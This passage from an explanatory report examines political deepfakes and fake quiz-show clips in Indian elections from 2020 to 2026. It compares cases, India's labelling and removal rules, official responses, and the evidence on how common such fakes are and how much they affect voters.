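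The labelling duty applies to "synthetically generated information", which Chronicle India's *Information Technology Amendment Rules, 2026* summarises as audio-visual material "created or altered using algorithms" so that it looks real. Taken literally, this could include a mimic's recording laid over old footage in ordinary editing software, which also runs on algorithms, although most coverage treats the term as another name for AI content. The rules exempt routine and good-faith editing, which does not include forging a quiz question. A court could still decide that the government meant only AI.

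| Duty in force today | Who must act | Does it depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Code: no distorted attacks on opponents | Parties and candidates, once an election is announced | No |
| 2024 directive: remove false content within three hours | Parties | No |
| 2025 advisory: label synthetic campaign material | Parties and candidates | Yes, or on some other synthetic method |
| 2025 advisory: remove manipulated content within three hours | Parties, for their official accounts | No |
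| 2026 rules: label synthetic material | Platforms and users | Probably, though the wording may be wider |
| 2026 rules: remove unlawful content within three hours | Platforms, after a court or authority flags it | No |

The criminal law also applies whether or not a clip was made with AI. A new code replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024, but defamation and forgery to harm a reputation are still offences. If somebody posted the October clip today, the duty to label it might depend on how the voice was made, while the duties to remove it would depend on who had posted it and who complained.

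A similar case occurred in November 2026, ahead of state elections in Punjab. *AI video triggers legal notice to Amitabh Bachchan and Sony Tv* (Divya JS, 2026) describes an AI-generated clip, also made from season 14 of KBC, in which Bachchan seems to ask where criminals are unafraid to bomb police stations. RP Singh, a national spokesperson for the BJP, shared it on X on 19 November to attack Punjab's governing Aam Aadmi Party. A spokesperson for that party blamed another party, the Shiromani Akali Dal, for making it. The only legal step that followed was against Sony and Bachchan, whose show had been faked. A lawyer for a Punjab resident demanded a public apology from them, while admitting that he wasn't sure the video was real. Five days after Singh's post, there was still no formal case.

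Delhi police acted much faster that same week over an altered speech by the BJP's national president, Nitin Nabin. Prokerala's *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin* (2026) reports that six BJP representatives complained to a senior officer on Monday 23 November and asked for a forensic examination of the video. The cyber unit had registered an FIR by the next afternoon. The same national rules applied to both videos, so the difference probably had more to do with who complained and how hard they pressed the complaint than with the law.

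## How the episode compares with other early Indian election deepfakes

The KBC clips were not India's first election deepfakes, even if AI made their voices. Reporters usually describe two videos from Delhi in February 2020 as the first. In them, a politician appeared to speak for his own party.

### Four other cases

On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi voted, two 44-second videos spread on WhatsApp in which Manoj Tiwari, the BJP's president in the city, appeared to attack Delhi's government. One was in English and the other in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect that many of the city's migrant workers speak. VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election* (2020) explains how a communications firm, The Ideaz Factory, made them. The firm hired a dubbing artist to imitate Tiwari reading a new script, laid the recording over an old video of him, and used a lip-sync algorithm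 trained on his speeches to match his mouth to the words. Its strategist, Sagar Vishnoi, said its technology could not yet generate Tiwari's voice. The Tiwari videos therefore combined a human impression with AI-generated lip movements, whereas the makers of the KBC clips changed the voice and apparently left Bachchan's lips unaltered.

People often call the Tiwari videos consensual, and VICE reported that the BJP had vetted and approved the script. The party changed its account after critics objected. ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried* (2020) quotes Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the Delhi BJP's social media, as saying that the party was a "victim of this technology" and that somebody had used it "without our consent". But Bakshi also said that the party had sent the Haryanvi video to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and that a colleague had then asked the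 makers for an English one. None of the main reports quotes Tiwari on whether he agreed. Viewers were not warned that the videos were altered. Vishnoi rejected the word "deepfake" but said in The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* (2020) that the video should have carried a disclaimer.

In Telangana, a southern state that voted on 30 November 2023, the fake did show an opponent saying something he had not said. K.T. Rama Rao was a minister and a leader of the governing party, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS). Telangana Today's *Desperate Congress resorts to deepfake video on KTR* (2023) reported on polling day that the state Congress party's official X account had shared a video in which he seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. The South China Morning Post reported that the video had more than half a million views on that account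 and called it AI-generated. Neither outlet cites a test showing that AI was used. Gutta, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, describes a Rama Rao campaign video with pro-Congress slogans added over it, an edit that doesn't require AI, though this may be a different clip.

The BRS had complained to the Election Commission and the state's police chief before the vote. According to NDTV, it cited "reliable sources" in accusing Congress of making deepfakes of several BRS leaders, and said it expected the clips to circulate. It identified no specific clip, which would have left officials little to act on, and there appear to be no reports that they acted. Rama Rao had also dismissed a "leaked" audio clip that Congress shared on 22 November as "false" or "deep fake", according to The Siasat Daily's *‘Scamgress’ propaganda*. Such denials also need checking, as a 2023 case from Tamil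 Nadu shows. According to Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024), a state minister there said that AI had fabricated two embarrassing recordings of him, but experts concluded that somebody might have tampered with the first and that the second was authentic.

The closest match to the KBC clips came in April 2024, as a national election began. In two videos, the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to say that Modi had broken his promises, and both videos ended with the Congress symbol and slogan. Tabla's *Deepfakes of stars hinder elections*, a Reuters report, says the videos were viewed over half a million times in about a week. A Congress spokesperson, Sujata Paul, had shared the Singh video with her 16,000 followers, and her post alone had 438,000 views two days later. She told Reuters she knew that X had marked it "manipulated media" but thought the man was a lookalike.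 Both actors disowned the videos. Chowdhury (2024), in *The Problem With Wrongly Labelling Real Or Edited Videos As 'Deepfakes'*, reports that BOOM found evidence of AI voice cloning in both. Khan went to the police in Mumbai. After a complaint from Singh's father, the state's cyber police opened a case against an X account whose handle suggests it was Paul's. Reuters could not find out who had made the videos.

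The strongest official response was to a video made without AI. In late April 2024, the video seemed to show Amit Shah, the home minister, promising to end the quotas that reserve government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes and tribes. BOOM found that somebody had spliced together parts of a speech in which he proposed ending quotas for Muslims in Telangana. Modi nevertheless told a rally that the video was made with AI, and several news outlets called it a deepfake. The OECD's database of AI incidents also calls it a deepfake, but its summaries are machine-written and often attribute incidents to AI because a news report used the word "deepfake".

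The same database, in OECD's *Congress Accused of Using Deepfake for Political Propaganda* (2024), collects headlines about the response to the video. The BJP complained to the Election Commission. Delhi's police, who answer to Shah's ministry, opened a case and summoned Telangana's chief minister. Telangana's police arrested five Congress workers, and X withheld the account of the party's Jharkhand branch. South China Morning Post's *India’s Congress official arrested over alleged doctored video* reports that police also arrested Arun Reddy, the national party's social media chief, in early May. A Delhi court later granted him bail. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections* (2024) adds that the video prompted the Commission to warn parties about misusing AI tools, although the video was made without them.

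| Case | Who was impersonated, and with what consent | Target | Who shared it | Evidence of AI | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari, 2020 | Tiwari; party approval, later denied | Delhi's government | Delhi BJP | Strong: the maker described the method | Nothing reported |
| KBC clips, 2023 | Bachchan; none | Chouhan and the BJP | Congress accounts and supporters | No published test | State government called the October clip fake; no known police case |
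| Rama Rao, 2023 | Rama Rao; none | Rama Rao and the BRS | Official Telangana Congress account | Press assertion only | Nothing reported |
| Khan and Singh, 2024 | Both actors; none | Modi | A Congress spokesperson and others | Good: BOOM found voice cloning | Police cases |
| Shah, 2024 | Shah; none (his own words, spliced) | Shah and the BJP | Congress politicians and accounts | BOOM found ordinary editing | Police cases, summonses, arrests, Commission warning |

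### A borrowed quizmaster

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI portrayals of candidates by whether they promote or attack the person shown and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. It reserves "deepfake" for hidden attacks and uses "auth fake" for hidden portrayals that the candidate has authorised, which is roughly what the Tiwari videos were. The KBC clips would fit this scheme badly even if someone proved that AI made them, because they show Bachchan without demeaning him and attack someone else.

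This made the clips harder for Chouhan to rebut. Rama Rao could refute the video of him by saying that he had never asked anyone to vote for Congress, but Chouhan does not speak in the October clip, so he had no statement to deny. Sony and the contestant could deny that the quiz question was real, but that did not address the accusation of empty promises. The Khan and Singh videos also use an entertainer to attack a politician, but a film star who tells people how to vote is only giving an opinion, while viewers expect a quiz host to know the correct answer.

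Claims that the October clip was a "first" are weak. The Tiwari videos were earlier, and so was the temple clip, another fake KBC question from the same campaign. ThePrint called even the Tiwari videos only the "first known instance", having found, in its own research, a deepfake of Delhi's chief minister speaking Punjabi. A narrower claim, such as that the October clip was the first hostile voice clone in an Indian campaign, would need proof that the voice was cloned.

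### Did the clips affect the election?

The BJP won more than 160 of the 230 seats in Madhya Pradesh, according to Rebelo, and then replaced Chouhan as chief minister with Mohan Yadav. Neither event shows how much influence the clips had. The party had been distancing itself from Chouhan since the summer, and the landslide shows only that the clips did not win the election for Congress. They could have lost the BJP some votes, put off people who learned they were fake, or had no effect. Nobody appears to have tried to find out by comparing similar voters who had and had not seen them.

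The only published view count is for the temple clip on X, which had almost 600,000 views. If each view had come from a different voter in the state, the post would have reached about 1 per cent of the electorate. Persuading a small part of that audience might have mattered in an election as close as the one in 2018, but it would not have changed who governed in 2023. Other copies must have added to the audience, but it is not known by how much.

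Results in other elections also don't show whether deepfakes changed votes. The BJP lost Delhi in 2020 after sending out the Tiwari videos, and the BRS lost Telangana after Congress shared the Rama Rao clip. The South China Morning Post wrote that deepfakes were "already swaying voters" in state elections, but its only evidence was examples of fakes and the election results. Gilles Verniers, a political scientist, told the Reuters Institute in 2024 that social scientists were not yet measuring the real impact of deepfakes.

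The main reasons for concern are WhatsApp and cost. A political consultant told Outlook Business that by the time a platform removes a deepfake, it is already in hundreds of WhatsApp groups. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the company nor a fact-checker can see what is spreading in private groups. Corrections may not keep pace with sharing. Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp at Rutgers University, told Context in *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) that fact-checkers had already dealt with 40 per cent of the viral content people were forwarding.

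Claims about reach on WhatsApp deserve some suspicion. Bakshi told VICE that the Tiwari videos had reached about 15 million people through 5,800 groups. WhatsApp then capped groups at 256 members, so the groups held fewer than 1.5 million people, and the rest would have had to receive the videos through forwarding.

The drop in the time and skill needed to make a deepfake is easier to document. In 2020 a professional firm had to hire a mimic because it couldn't synthesise Tiwari's voice. Rebelo cloned the voices of Chouhan and Nath within seconds for her January 2024 article, without any coding. Jadoun, the deepfake maker, told the South China Morning Post that a 60-second video had once taken his team 15 days, and that anyone could now make a deepfake in under three minutes from a single image.

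AI fakes were uncommon, even though they were cheap to make. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* is the most relevant study because its data overlap with the first two KBC clips. About 400 people in rural India donated data from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella had over 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023 examined by hand. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6 per cent, were AI-generated. Most of these were images or videos, such as pictures of an imaginary railway station.

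The donors were volunteers, not a random sample, and the data came mainly from neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, which had no state election that autumn. People checking items by hand would also spot a strange-looking picture more easily than a good voice clone, so the true share could be higher. It would have to be many times higher to match the share of ordinary misinformation. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) classed 26 per cent of the viral content in its Indian sample as misinformation.

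Evidence from the 2024 national election also suggests that deceptive deepfakes were relatively rare. A BOOM journalist told New Lines Magazine that only 12 of the 258 fact-checks BOOM carried out from March to May concerned AI-generated images or videos, though that count depends on what fact-checkers noticed and chose to check. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people, 37 of them in India just after the election, and heard of relatively few deceptive deepfakes. The interviewees included consultants and influencers who made political content, as well as people trying to catch fakes. Many Indian creators made their use of AI obvious because they feared defamation charges or losing clients. Those fears apply to people with a reputation and a business to protect, and much less to someone like the unknown maker of the KBC clips.

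The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines suspect media for Indian fact-checkers, wrote for the World Economic Forum (2024) that it had seen fewer deepfakes during the election but more videos with synthetic audio tracks. The KBC clips would also be videos with synthetic audio if their voices were cloned.

Lyu, the computer scientist who tested the four politician videos, gave Rebelo a different reason for restraint. People "often get facts from many other channels", he said, so one AI-generated voice may not be enough to change everyone's opinion. This seems right for a claim that voters can check, such as whether Nath would stop a monthly payment. It applies less well to the October clip, which supported an opinion that many voters had already heard from Congress. The studies also count only AI content. If a mimic voiced the KBC clips, they belong with the ordinary doctored videos that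 made up most of the problem, and the low share of AI content is no reason to worry less about them.

### State elections in 2025 and 2026

The method behind the KBC clips reappeared before Delhi's election in early 2025. Newschecker's *Pankaj Tripathi’s UPI Ad Campaign Manipulated To Target The BJP* describes a 32-second video based on an advertisement for UPI, India's instant payment system, in which the actor Pankaj Tripathi plays a peanut seller. In the altered version, he reads out a message from the BJP asking for his vote and says he is no fool. Several X users linked to the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed Delhi, shared it. Newschecker found that the video had been digitally edited, but this finding does not establish whether AI generated the voice.

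By then some parties were also publishing AI attacks under their own names. In September 2025, months before Assam's 2026 election, the state BJP's official account posted a 31-second AI-generated video called "Assam without BJP". Alt News reports that it showed Muslim "infiltrators" taking over government land, tea estates and an airport, and included a message urging viewers to choose their vote carefully. The Delhi BJP, by contrast, had called itself a victim of AI in 2020, within days of the first press report. The Assam party evidently saw no need to leave such attacks to supporters, but two examples can't establish a trend, and the Telangana Congress had already used its official account for the Rama Rao clip in 2023.

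The Election Commission's response to political deepfakes has changed since 2020, at least on paper. *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond* (Chowdhury, 2020) reported that a Commission spokesperson, asked about them that February, said "There is no such issue in my knowledge". The Commission now has labelling and removal rules for parties. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies expect political deepfakes on a much larger scale in the 2027 state elections.

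Courts will also order removals. webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026) covers a November ruling in favour of Delhi's chief minister, unconnected to any election. The judges objected that the material damaged Gupta's dignity. A fake quiz question that lists four chief ministers without insulting them might be harder to remove on that ground.
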